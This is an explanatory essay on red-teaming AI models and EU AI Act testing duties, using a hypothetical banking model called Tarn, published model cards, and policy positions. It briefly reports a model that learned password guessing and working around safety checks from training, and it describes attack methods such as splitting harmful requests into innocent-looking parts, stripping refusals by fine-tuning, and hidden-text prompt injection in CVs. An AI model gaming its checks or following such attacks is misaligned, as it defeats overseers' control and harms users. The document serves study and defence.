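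Automated attackers search for every variation of such a discovery. Typically, one language model writes an attack, the target replies, another model scores the reply, and the attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT works along these lines and has moved its team from fully manual probing to probing with automated support. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many requests). But an automated attacker only finds what its scoring model counts as a success. If the scoring model isn't set up to treat a polite, well-organised call script as dangerous, the attacker will pass over thousands of them.

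Only a human uplift trial can show whether the model makes a real difference to a criminal. The organisers randomly choose which participants may use the model, and graders score everyone's work without knowing who had it.

Human uplift trials are rare and usually small. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one for biological weapons. In its trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With ten people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a very large effect, around 1.3 standard deviations.

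A trial with beginners can also expose failures that don't show up in a trial with experts. In the exercises on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that the model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Expert testers can therefore overestimate what a beginner would achieve with the same model.

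The company runs its own one-day trial with 40 volunteers and an imaginary bank. Twenty use the version of Tarn that no longer refuses. The other twenty have web search and an older open-weight model, since the fraudsters would have those anyway. The Tarn group averages 5.9 out of 10 and the other group 5.4, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. The difference is half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 1.8, so Tarn may add nothing or nearly two points. The company would need a far larger trial to find out which.

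### Grading the answers

A red-team exercise needs a definition of success. Tarn's fraud investigators score each answer from 0 to 3, where 2 means that a criminal could use it after light editing, and they count a score of 2 or higher as a success. Raising the threshold to 3 would lower every success rate without any change in the model, which is one reason rates from different developers are hard to compare.

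The investigators don't have time to read 2,000 conversations closely, so a language model grades the automated attacks first and flags 140 as successful. The investigators read all 140 and confirm 112. They also read a random 186 of the 1,860 conversations that the grader passed as safe, and find one success. If that sample is representative, the grader missed about ten in all. The estimate is therefore 112 + 10 = 122 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 6.1%. Because this estimate relies on a single miss in the sample, it is uncertain; as many as 3% of the passed conversations could be successes, which would put the success rate at 8.4%.

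Repeated sampling matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Microsoft's testers looked for gender bias in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

### From a success rate to a risk

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that the rate describes one test session and may differ in the next. The rate is also useful only if the test questions are relevant, since a banking chatbot that refuses to answer a thousand questions about explosives may still reveal account details.

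The most awkward result to interpret is zero. All 300 of the direct requests to Tarn fail, but that does not mean the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

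If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 1%. Halving that bound takes twice as many attempts. A failure rate of one in 100,000 could still mean 100 failures a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. To rule out that rate, a team would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

And 1% is not a small number for someone who can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

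1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

Software can make 100 attempts in minutes, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can do it unobserved.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. The 300 direct requests to Tarn are really 30 different requests, each sent ten times. If the model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the repeats add less information than new requests would. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

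n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts give only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. If the repeats always give the same answer, the 300 attempts are equivalent to 30 and the bound is 10%. When no attempt succeeds, the team can't estimate ρ from its own data, so it can't tell which bound to use.

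The results of the automated attacks on Tarn are just as uneven. The attacks cover 40 scenarios with 50 attempts each. If every attempt had the same 6.1% chance of success, about 38 scenarios would produce at least one success, but only 12 do. Tarn is quite weak in a few scenarios and solid in most, so the 6.1% average doesn't describe its performance in either group.

Anthropic's figures show the same pattern. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, then made 200 prompt injection attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the odds of all 200 failing in any one scenario would be about four in a billion, yet they all failed in nine. Anthropic publishes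 both figures, but a company or a critic could cite only the one that suits its case.

The attempts aren't a random sample either, because drawing one would require a list of all the attacks that future adversaries will use, and no such list exists. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to more attempts of the same kind, by the same attacker, against the same version. Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, about six times the first attacker's 9.26%. A statistical margin around 9.26% would not have covered that result. The test can also overstate the risk, because Gray Swan optimised both attackers on the scenarios used in the test, and real attackers seldom know their target so well.

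It can even be unclear which model is being tested. Fable 5.1's filters send suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first of these tests, the older model answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and all the successful attacks were against it. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. By the 3/n rule, that would put an upper bound of 0.8% on its attack success rate. But the filters had already diverted the most suspicious requests, so this figure probably makes the model look safer than it is.

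Some testers prefer to measure how much an attack would cost. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one's safeguards reliably. This fits the aim, which Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow from computer security, of making an attack cost more than it is worth. Cost is also a better measure than average success rate when attackers learn, because someone who has found an attack that works can try it again for little money.

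### A published exercise: Claude Fable 5.1

The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, illustrates what a large developer does before a release. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside firms attacked the safeguards. Anthropic has since released a successor (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

One of these firms, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on publicly known software flaws. It got none from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational. Six of these attempts failed to produce a working attack, and the other four succeeded only with the help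 of a second, weaker model.

Whether those four count as failures depends on which adversary the exercise assumes. Anthropic stresses that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but it doesn't report testing this. A real attacker can also use two models, so an exercise that had specified such an attacker at the outset would have had to count the four as successes.

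For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with a helpful-only version of its model and to rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No one gave it a 4. Because there were few raters and their scores varied widely, the scores are better treated as informed opinions than as a measurement.

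Anthropic studied the behaviour of Mythos 5.1 by having other models put it through about 4,100 simulated sessions, based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, and another model scored its behaviour on several dozen scales. The weak spots Anthropic lists for this audit include very long tasks, groups of agents working together, and languages other than English. The audit can also miss rare behaviour, since something that happens in one session in 10,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 4,100. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest behaviour. It also monitors how its staff use the model, and found Fable 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

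### Reporting, fixing and retesting

A useful report gives readers enough detail to judge the numbers. It should state which version of Tarn the team attacked, who the attackers were, how long they had, how many attempts they made across how many scenarios, and how the graders decided whether an attempt had succeeded. The prompts that worked should go to the company but be left out of the public version, since anyone could use them against the published model.

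Other developers may also need to know about flaws found in one developer's model. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let researchers extract training data from a model. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams address them. Some risks can be fixed completely. The video product with the outdated component, for example, needed an update and some isolation from the network. Weaknesses in the model itself can rarely be removed completely, so developers mostly try to make them harder to exploit. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Sometimes training causes the weakness. Anthropic traced the password guessing to training tasks that had rewarded it. It found that about half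 of its computer-use environments encouraged cheating or left room for it, and withdrew them from future training runs, though Mythos 5.1 had already learned the habit.

A retest should repeat old attacks to check that the repair worked and add new ones to check that it generalises. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

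The company gives Tarn further training on the successful attacks and variations of them, and the team repeats its tests:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 300 direct requests, share successful | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 automated attacks, original set, share successful | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 new automated attacks on the repaired model, share successful | – | 3.5% |
| 300 direct requests to a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing, share successful | 95% | 94% |
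| 200 harmless banking questions, share refused | 1% | 4% |

If the company reported only the second row, it could say it had cut successful attacks by more than 90%. Against new attacks the reduction is less than half, and some honest customers are now refused when they ask about their own bank. The two fraudsters can still remove the refusals for €200, so almost nothing has changed for them.

The company could keep the parameters private and offer Tarn as an online service, where it can filter requests and close fraudsters' accounts. It could also decide that Tarn adds too little to what criminals already have to justify withholding it, though its small trial can't settle that. Either way, it has to decide before publication because, as Sinha and colleagues note, developers cannot fix an open model's flaws in copies that people have already downloaded.

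## The case for testing every foundation model

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, made the plainest demand for universal red teaming two days after negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023), he approved of the testing duty for models with systemic risk but called the rules for all other models toothless, since they covered little beyond transparency and copyright. He wanted to add cybersecurity, content moderation and "mandatory red teaming for all FMs" (foundation models).

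He gave his reasons three days later in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). He argued that red teaming was already best practice in the industry, and that smaller models trained with around 10^24 FLOP, such as Google's Bard and the original ChatGPT, also posed safety and security risks that should not be left to self-regulation. He also pointed to Mixtral 8x7B, which the French start-up Mistral had released openly just after the deal. It was much smaller than GPT-3.5 but matched or beat it on many benchmarks.

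Existing industry practice is a good argument that mandatory red teaming is feasible, but a weaker argument that it would change much. It would mostly add paperwork for companies that already red-team their models, so the benefit would have to come from those that test little or not at all.

Hacker's examples of harm include hate speech, misinformation, bad advice about physical or mental health, malware, and help with biological and chemical terrorism. These need different tests. He wanted a model's output to comply with the law of every member state where people can use it, so a red team looking for illegal content would need lawyers from several countries, while one testing for help with weapons would need biologists and chemists. A small model can clearly write hate speech, but it would take evidence to show that it could help a terrorist. The case for testing every model is therefore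 easiest to make for illegal content, which is mostly outside the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out.

### One repair instead of a thousand

Hacker's main argument is economic and comes from the theory of accident law. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider.

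Suppose a model readily writes convincing phishing emails, and a thousand companies have built products on it, all of which inherit the flaw. Each company could add its own filter, or the provider could retrain the model once. The provider also knows the model best and is usually the only one with access to the training data. If the law exempts the provider, the work moves to the thousand companies. Hacker argues on Verfassungsblog that fixing the error "a thousand times is worse than tackling the problem once at the source". He thought providers could afford to comply, citing an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit, that compliance would come to roughly 1% of development costs.

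The argument can be written as a comparison. Let T be what it costs the provider to test and repair the model, n the number of products built on it, and d what each downstream company would otherwise spend on the same problem. The provider is the cheaper avoider if T < n × d. But the provider's test may miss the flaw, and the repair may not last. If v is the chance that the test finds the flaw and s is the share of products in which the repair still works, the provider's effort saves money overall only when

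T < v × s × n × d

If the provider's test (T) costs €300,000 and the downstream work (d) costs €2,000 per product, both invented figures, the downstream work for a thousand products would cost €2 million. Even if the test finds the flaw only half the time and the repair lasts in only 60% of products, the expected saving is €600,000, twice the cost of the test. With a hundred products, the expected saving is €60,000, a fifth of the test's cost.

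The least-cost argument is strong for a model that many companies build on, but it fails for one that hardly anyone uses, and a universal duty to test would cover both. By itself, the argument supports a duty that depends on how widely companies use a model, which training compute doesn't measure.

The formula leaves out harms that downstream companies would never have prevented. A terrorist can download a model that no business has built on, and then n is irrelevant. For such harms, the case for testing depends on how likely and how severe they are, and Hacker's efficiency argument adds little.

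The argument also leaves open what form the provider's duty should take. Calabresi was writing about liability, and a legislator could make providers pay for the damage their models cause and let them decide how much to test. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) explains why that might not be enough. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof in cases involving machine learning, but it covers only certain kinds of harm. For the rest, victims usually have to prove fault under national law, which can be impossible when several companies have worked on the model. A small provider also couldn't pay for the damage from a mass-casualty attack, so liability would give it too little reason to prevent one.

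### Whether the assumptions hold

The thousand-to-one comparison holds only if testers can find a flaw by attacking the model on its own. This is mostly true for dangerous capabilities. If a model can write working malware, for example, a competent team with access to the bare model has a fair chance of finding out.

Red teaming a foundation model often misses harms that depend on how someone later uses it. Hacker and Holweg describe a factory maintenance chatbot that endangers workers by taking its answers from outdated manuals. In another example, a company trains a model further on human feedback but leaves out the warning signs of a mental health crisis, and the chatbot then gives harmful advice to someone who is suicidal. The original provider could have red-teamed the model for months without finding either problem, because neither existed yet.

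Some harms arise from how models combine with each other or with platforms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of financial institutions whose models learned from similar data and so react the same way in a crisis, worsening market swings. Each model might pass its own red-team exercise. Hacker et al. also discuss xAI's Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. A red team could have discovered that Grok would make such images, but the harm reached that scale because the model was combined with a platform where users could spread them.

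The comparison also depends on the provider's repair still working after other people modify the model. Hacker himself warned in 2023 that people can easily remove a downloadable model's safety layers, sometimes without meaning to. In the Tarn example, an engineer removed them on purpose for €200. Hacker and Holweg add that even a little fine-tuning on biased or risky data can give a model a new risk profile. So the repair mostly lasts only where the provider hosts the model and controls what customers can change.

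Testing an open-weight model can be worthwhile even if the repair is temporary, because the provider may decide not to publish the parameters after seeing the results. But the benefit then comes from withholding the model, and a law that only requires testing leaves that decision to the provider.

Hacker and Holweg respond to both problems by dividing the testing. The provider tests the base model under general conditions, and the company that adapts it tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. Running the same tests on both versions shows where a fault came from. If an insurer's chatbot discriminates against some customers and the base model does too, the provider is responsible. If only the adapted version discriminates, the cause is probably the insurer's data.

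This requires an unmodified copy of the original model, so they propose a voluntary repository where providers could deposit one. A provider that didn't would face a legal presumption that its model was at fault, which it could rebut with other evidence. Their plan still includes testing the base model, using standardised benchmarks, but it is milder than Hacker's 2023 demand. Companies that make only minor changes could skip testing before release.

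Finally, the provider has to be identifiable. This is easy when OpenAI sells access to a model it trained, but harder when one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third distils the result into a smaller model, and a fourth sells that under its own name. Hacker and Holweg would treat the distilled model as new and its maker as a provider. They would also treat a company that fine-tunes a model as a provider if its changes considerably worsened the model's risks, even if the compute it used fell well below the Commission's one-third criterion.

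Companies may also arrange their affairs so that the duty falls on someone else. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies the ways a firm might do this under the AI Act and calls such behaviour "avoision", a blend of lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A universal duty would remove the temptation to train a model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. But a small company that now has little to lose by being a provider would have more reason to avoid becoming one.

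### Which models the campaigners meant

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, replied with *Protect the EU AI Act*. *Protect the EU AI Act* said that mandatory internal and external testing of models, "like red teaming", was essential for deciding whether a model is fit for the EU market.

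The Future of Life Institute made an argument similar to Hacker's but put more weight on incentives. It said that if the law burdens the companies that build applications, the model's provider has little reason to design good safeguards, and those companies know much less about the model than the provider does. Opponents had compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose maker can't stop a buyer from hitting someone. The Institute answered that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens, and that rules on how a technology is developed can reduce the harm it does, regardless of who uses it.

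It set no minimum model size. But it argued against a complete exemption and focused on commercial providers, naming OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, so it probably did not call for red-teaming every model that a university publishes.

In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels, recommended that every foundation model, including open-source ones, should pass an assessment by an accredited third party before going on the market. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe, much as the maker of a high-risk medical device does in the United States. The AI Office could add duties for exceptionally capable models and partially exempt models of public benefit, such as those that volunteers develop together. The institute also wanted vetted outside researchers to be able to red-team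 the models, but it did not ask for a red-team exercise on each one.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked for less in *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to members of the European Parliament. Mozilla argued that some risks depend on the context of use while others "can best — or only — be addressed upstream". It wanted a broad definition covering any general-purpose system, including smaller models trained on a lot of data, and lighter duties for open-source developers. The letter does not mention red teaming. Mozilla welcomed Parliament's plan to involve independent experts in testing, but warned that this could become a box-ticking exercise unless the law defined "independent".

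All three, like Hacker, wanted duties at the level of the model. Hacker was more or less alone among them in wanting compulsory red teaming of every model.

### Three demands that people often merge

Hacker's statement of December 2023 contains three separate proposals, and they would have very different effects. Tarn, the open-weight model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, shows how:

| Proposal | Models it would affect | Consequence for Tarn |
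|---|---|---|
| Red-team every foundation model | All of them | The company must test Tarn, and may then publish it |
| Lower the systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 FLOP | Those above the new line | The company takes on all the upper-level duties unless it can show that Tarn lacks high-impact capabilities |
| Prohibit full open release from about 10^23 FLOP | Capable open-weight models | The company may offer Tarn only as a hosted service, whatever the tests find |

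The first proposal adds one duty for everybody, while the second applies all the upper-tier duties, including incident reporting and cybersecurity, to a limited group. Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the threshold by delegated act because, as far as he knew, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. He thought that GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard already posed systemic risks. Developers now use far more compute, so the same threshold covers more models, which resolves part of his complaint. His point about small models that perform better than their training compute suggests still applies.

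The third proposal would have the largest effect, and it has held up the worst. Hacker suggested that developers should not release models above 10^23 FLOP, or above GPT-3.5's performance, for download, at least until researchers had learned how to build in lasting safety features. The Commission now uses 10^23 FLOP as its criterion for a general-purpose model, so a ban starting there would cover nearly every open-weight model that the Act regulates.

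Nobody has to accept the three together. Someone who values open models could support universal testing and oppose the ban, while someone who thinks tests of open-weight models achieve little, because users can undo the fixes, might prefer the ban to the tests.

### What the same authors have written since

Hacker still thinks the Act draws its line in the wrong place, but he now puts the objection differently. In their June 2026 conference paper, Hacker and colleagues focus on the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of systemic risk. They say it could refer to risks that only the most advanced models pose, risks that are significantly greater in those models, or any risk from abilities those models happen to have, such as writing text. They prefer the third reading but conclude that the second best fits the Act and the Commission's guidelines.

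If a systemic risk must be specific to advanced models, a danger that is equally great in large and small models is not systemic, however great it is. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found fabrication rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. False statements were a serious problem in both, but it is hard to call the risk specific to advanced models when the more advanced one did better. A model can also drop out of the definition as newer ones overtake it, while just as many people still use it. Hacker and colleagues point to older image models that people use to make fake nudes as evidence that a model needn't be advanced to do widespread harm.

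This is probably the best legal argument for widening the duty, but the paper does not call for testing every model. It recommends defining systemic risk separately from deciding which providers must comply with Article 55. To spare small firms or concentrate enforcement where the risk is most likely, a legislator could then "legitimately decide" to limit the duties by compute, capability, release date or company size, whereas Hacker's 2023 demand had no such limits.

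His practical proposals have become more modest too. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) consider a larger rearrangement of the rules for model providers unlikely for now. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop, and was supported by the German AI Association, an industry group. For general-purpose models, it recommends more disclosure from large companies that release open models and more frequent updates to the Code of Practice. It would also give companies that modify a model the right to run specified inputs on the original, so they can check whether a fault was already there. Its chapter on general-purpose model providers does not propose red teaming for all of them.

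The public argument in the autumn of 2026 has mostly been about enforcing existing duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the Commission's slow enforcement of the Act and its few resources for doing so, and in November reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Researchers are also trying to improve the existing tests. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes nine recommendations, all within the present upper level. GovAI found that providers' methods and baselines for testing biological risk differ so much that officials can hardly compare the results, and that providers pay less consistent attention to model versions that only trusted customers can use.

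## The case for a narrower duty

People who oppose red-teaming every model disagree about what the law should do instead. Some would require tests only for the most capable models, roughly as the Act does now. Others would test the products that companies build on the models instead of the models themselves, or require developers to make models safe without telling them how. Developers of open models separately complain that rules written with large companies in mind also apply to volunteers and universities.

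### Test only the most capable models

The case for a narrower duty rests on proportionality, the principle that the effort a law demands should match the harm it could prevent. Only a capable model can give serious help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. A model that gets basic chemistry wrong won't provide that help, however cleverly someone prompts it. Red-teaming it would also take time from biologists and security researchers who could be testing a stronger model.

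In expected-value terms, a test is worth its cost when

p × q × H > T

where p is the chance that the model would otherwise enable a particular disaster, q is the chance that the test leads someone to prevent it, H is the damage and T is the cost of the test. Suppose a test costs €300,000 and would prevent a €1 billion disaster a quarter of the time. It pays for itself if p is above 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. For a leading model with a 2% chance of enabling the disaster, the expected benefit is €5 million. For a small model with a chance of 1 in 100,000, it is €2,500.

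All these figures are invented, and changing them could change the conclusion. If the disaster would cost €100 billion, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 83,000, and quite modest models might be worth testing. Nobody can estimate p that precisely. The argument also applies only to harms that require a capable model, which excludes hate speech and phishing emails.

A law that singles out capable models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best measure available. It tends to rise with capability and is easy to calculate. It is hard to game, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when evaluation results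 and user counts don't yet exist.

Training with more compute also costs more. Assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore mostly affects developers who can afford to comply. At the same rate, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, less than many serious red-team exercises.

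Heim and Koessler still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because three loose links connect the two. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier. But some abilities appear suddenly or even get worse as models grow, and risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society copes. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

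They conclude that a cruder measure should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and less definitive. Crossing a compute threshold should require a developer to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. EU law already does something similar with online platforms, which must assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, even though risk does not suddenly rise at that number.

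In this scheme, red teaming is part of the closer scrutiny that follows the compute filter. The Act mostly fits, since a provider can contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. But Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. They would address a biased hiring tool through rules on hiring tools, and apply copyright and privacy rules to every model. Their view leaves room for a light testing duty on smaller models, if someone can identify a harm that requires little capability and that testing the model would reveal.

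Heim and Koessler are less definite about where the line should be. In mid-2024 they placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They described a threshold of 10^24 as very cautious and likely to produce the most false alarms, but thought it might be justified later if society adapted too slowly to more capable models. They also read the Act as aimed at a moving frontier, which would require updating the threshold. The Commission has left it at 10^25 while leading developers have gone well beyond that, so the present duty probably covers some models that Heim and Koessler would now place below the frontier.

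The main objection is that a threshold provides little information about the models below it. If only providers of models above the threshold have to red-team them, the first sign that a model below it is dangerous may be an incident. The Commission can designate such a model, but it needs some evidence to do so, and the provider has no duty to do the red teaming that would produce it. Proportionality therefore justifies exempting smaller models only if there is some other reason to think they are fairly harmless.

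### Test the products instead

The same model can suggest recipes and help an employer decide whom to interview. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), in which Italy, France and Germany jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models, argues from this that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe, a lobby group for computer and communications companies, likewise asked the negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models.

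This is a good argument about testing. Unlike someone attacking the bare model, someone attacking a finished hiring tool knows that an employer will feed it CVs, and can try adding a line of white text to a CV that tells the model to rank the applicant first. A product test also covers the filters and other software around the model.

The Act already has rules of this kind. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifetime. They must cope with errors and faults, and resist outsiders who try to change how they behave, for example by poisoning the training data or designing inputs to make the model go wrong. Article 9 requires makers to test these systems before putting them on the market, using measures they have defined in advance. Neither article mentions red teaming, but a company would probably struggle to show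 that its hiring tool resists CVs written to manipulate it without testing the tool on such CVs.

But these rules mainly cover a list of specified uses and the safety components of regulated products, so a general chatbot usually falls outside them. And the two fraudsters who download Tarn and build their own scam tool won't test it to protect bank customers. When misuse is deliberate, the provider may be the last law-abiding party able to test the model.

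Hacker and the Future of Life Institute stress in reply that product makers often lack the access they would need. Suppose the company behind the hiring tool accesses its model over the internet and finds that the white-text trick works. It can strip hidden text from CVs, limit what the model sees or change supplier, but it can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, leaving the company with test results for a model it no longer uses.

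Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. In a joint industry letter, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) favoured a similar approach, asking the EU to let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves. That may work between two large companies, but a start-up buying access from OpenAI or Google will mostly have to accept the terms offered.

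Article 15 also isn't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed it, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of those standards, on quality management, had been published. If lawmakers replaced the model duty with the product duty today, the Act would require neither kind of testing for another year.

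*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for a pause on the whole framework, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules but not the model duties, which for now is nearly the reverse of what people who wanted to regulate applications instead of the technology had sought. Lawmakers also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

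Product testing also comes too late for harm that happens before there is a product. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for legal rules on development itself. They point out that the models behind the summer 2026 cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States had not yet been released. These incidents seriously weaken the case for testing only products, but they also give little support to universal red teaming, because some of the harm came from the companies' own tests.

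### What two of the 2023 proposals would have required

The French, German and Italian paper would still have required every developer to provide a model card for each foundation model, explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. Red-teaming results were among the examples of what a card might contain. An AI governance body could have checked the cards. There would have been no sanctions at first, but the EU could have added them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and didn't correct the breaches.

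It isn't clear whether a developer would have had to run a red team to fill in its card. Italy, France and Germany called the scheme "mandatory self-regulation", and a company that tested little could probably have written a short card. But the scheme covered every model, and the three governments explicitly opposed two tiers. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) gives a commercial reason. The governments worried that customers would trust the smaller European providers less if only the large, mostly American ones had binding duties.

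Competitiveness was another argument for a narrower duty. The Decoder reported that Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, said countries had to regulate applications if they wanted to play in the top AI league. This may be a sound economic argument, but it would apply equally if most of the risk came from the models, so it can't show whether to test models or applications.

*Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) began from a similar premise but rejected the Spanish plan for a tier based on compute. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies and associations, issued the statement with the developers Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories objected that the tier didn't fit the Act's focus on uses, and they saw no correlation between compute and capabilities. The second claim is too strong, given the scaling research that Heim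 and Koessler cite.

But the signatories then proposed internal red teaming for all foundation models, following an approach that the AI Office would develop with stakeholders. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further obligations. Other developers would have needed regular red teaming before release by external testers whom the AI Office had vetted, and would have had to submit the results to the office.

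This is close to what Hacker asked for two months later, and it came from companies that would have had to do the work. That counts against the claim that European developers could not cope with a universal duty. But the companies also complained about bureaucracy in the same statement, and "internal red teaming" could mean anything from an afternoon with two engineers to several months of specialist work. It is unclear how they would have reacted to a demanding definition.

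### Require safety without prescribing the method

Google responded to the Spanish plan in October 2023 with a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google agreed that foundation models benefit from risk assessment and mitigation, and gave internal red teaming as one example, but it didn't want the law to fix the method. Developers had no settled standards for how much access to give testers, which weaknesses to look for or how to disclose them. A detailed method from 2023 would also have become outdated, because it would probably have been written for chatbots, and many of the worrying failures since then have involved agents.

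Google called "mandates for universal red-teaming by external parties" disproportionate. It doubted that there were enough qualified testers, and feared that people who worked for several competitors would learn all of those companies' secrets. It objected mainly to making outside testing compulsory, and would accept a requirement that providers have some approach to red teaming and disclose their methods, as long as they didn't have to share the results.

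Google rejected compute thresholds too, arguing that two models trained with the same amount of compute won't be equally safe if only one developer tests carefully. That is true, but a threshold like Heim and Koessler's only decides who has to test, so it doesn't assume equal safety. Google also warned that a compute threshold would miss less powerful models that might still be unsafe. Supporters of universal testing make the same point, and Google doesn't explain in its paper why it would drop the threshold instead of testing the smaller models as well.

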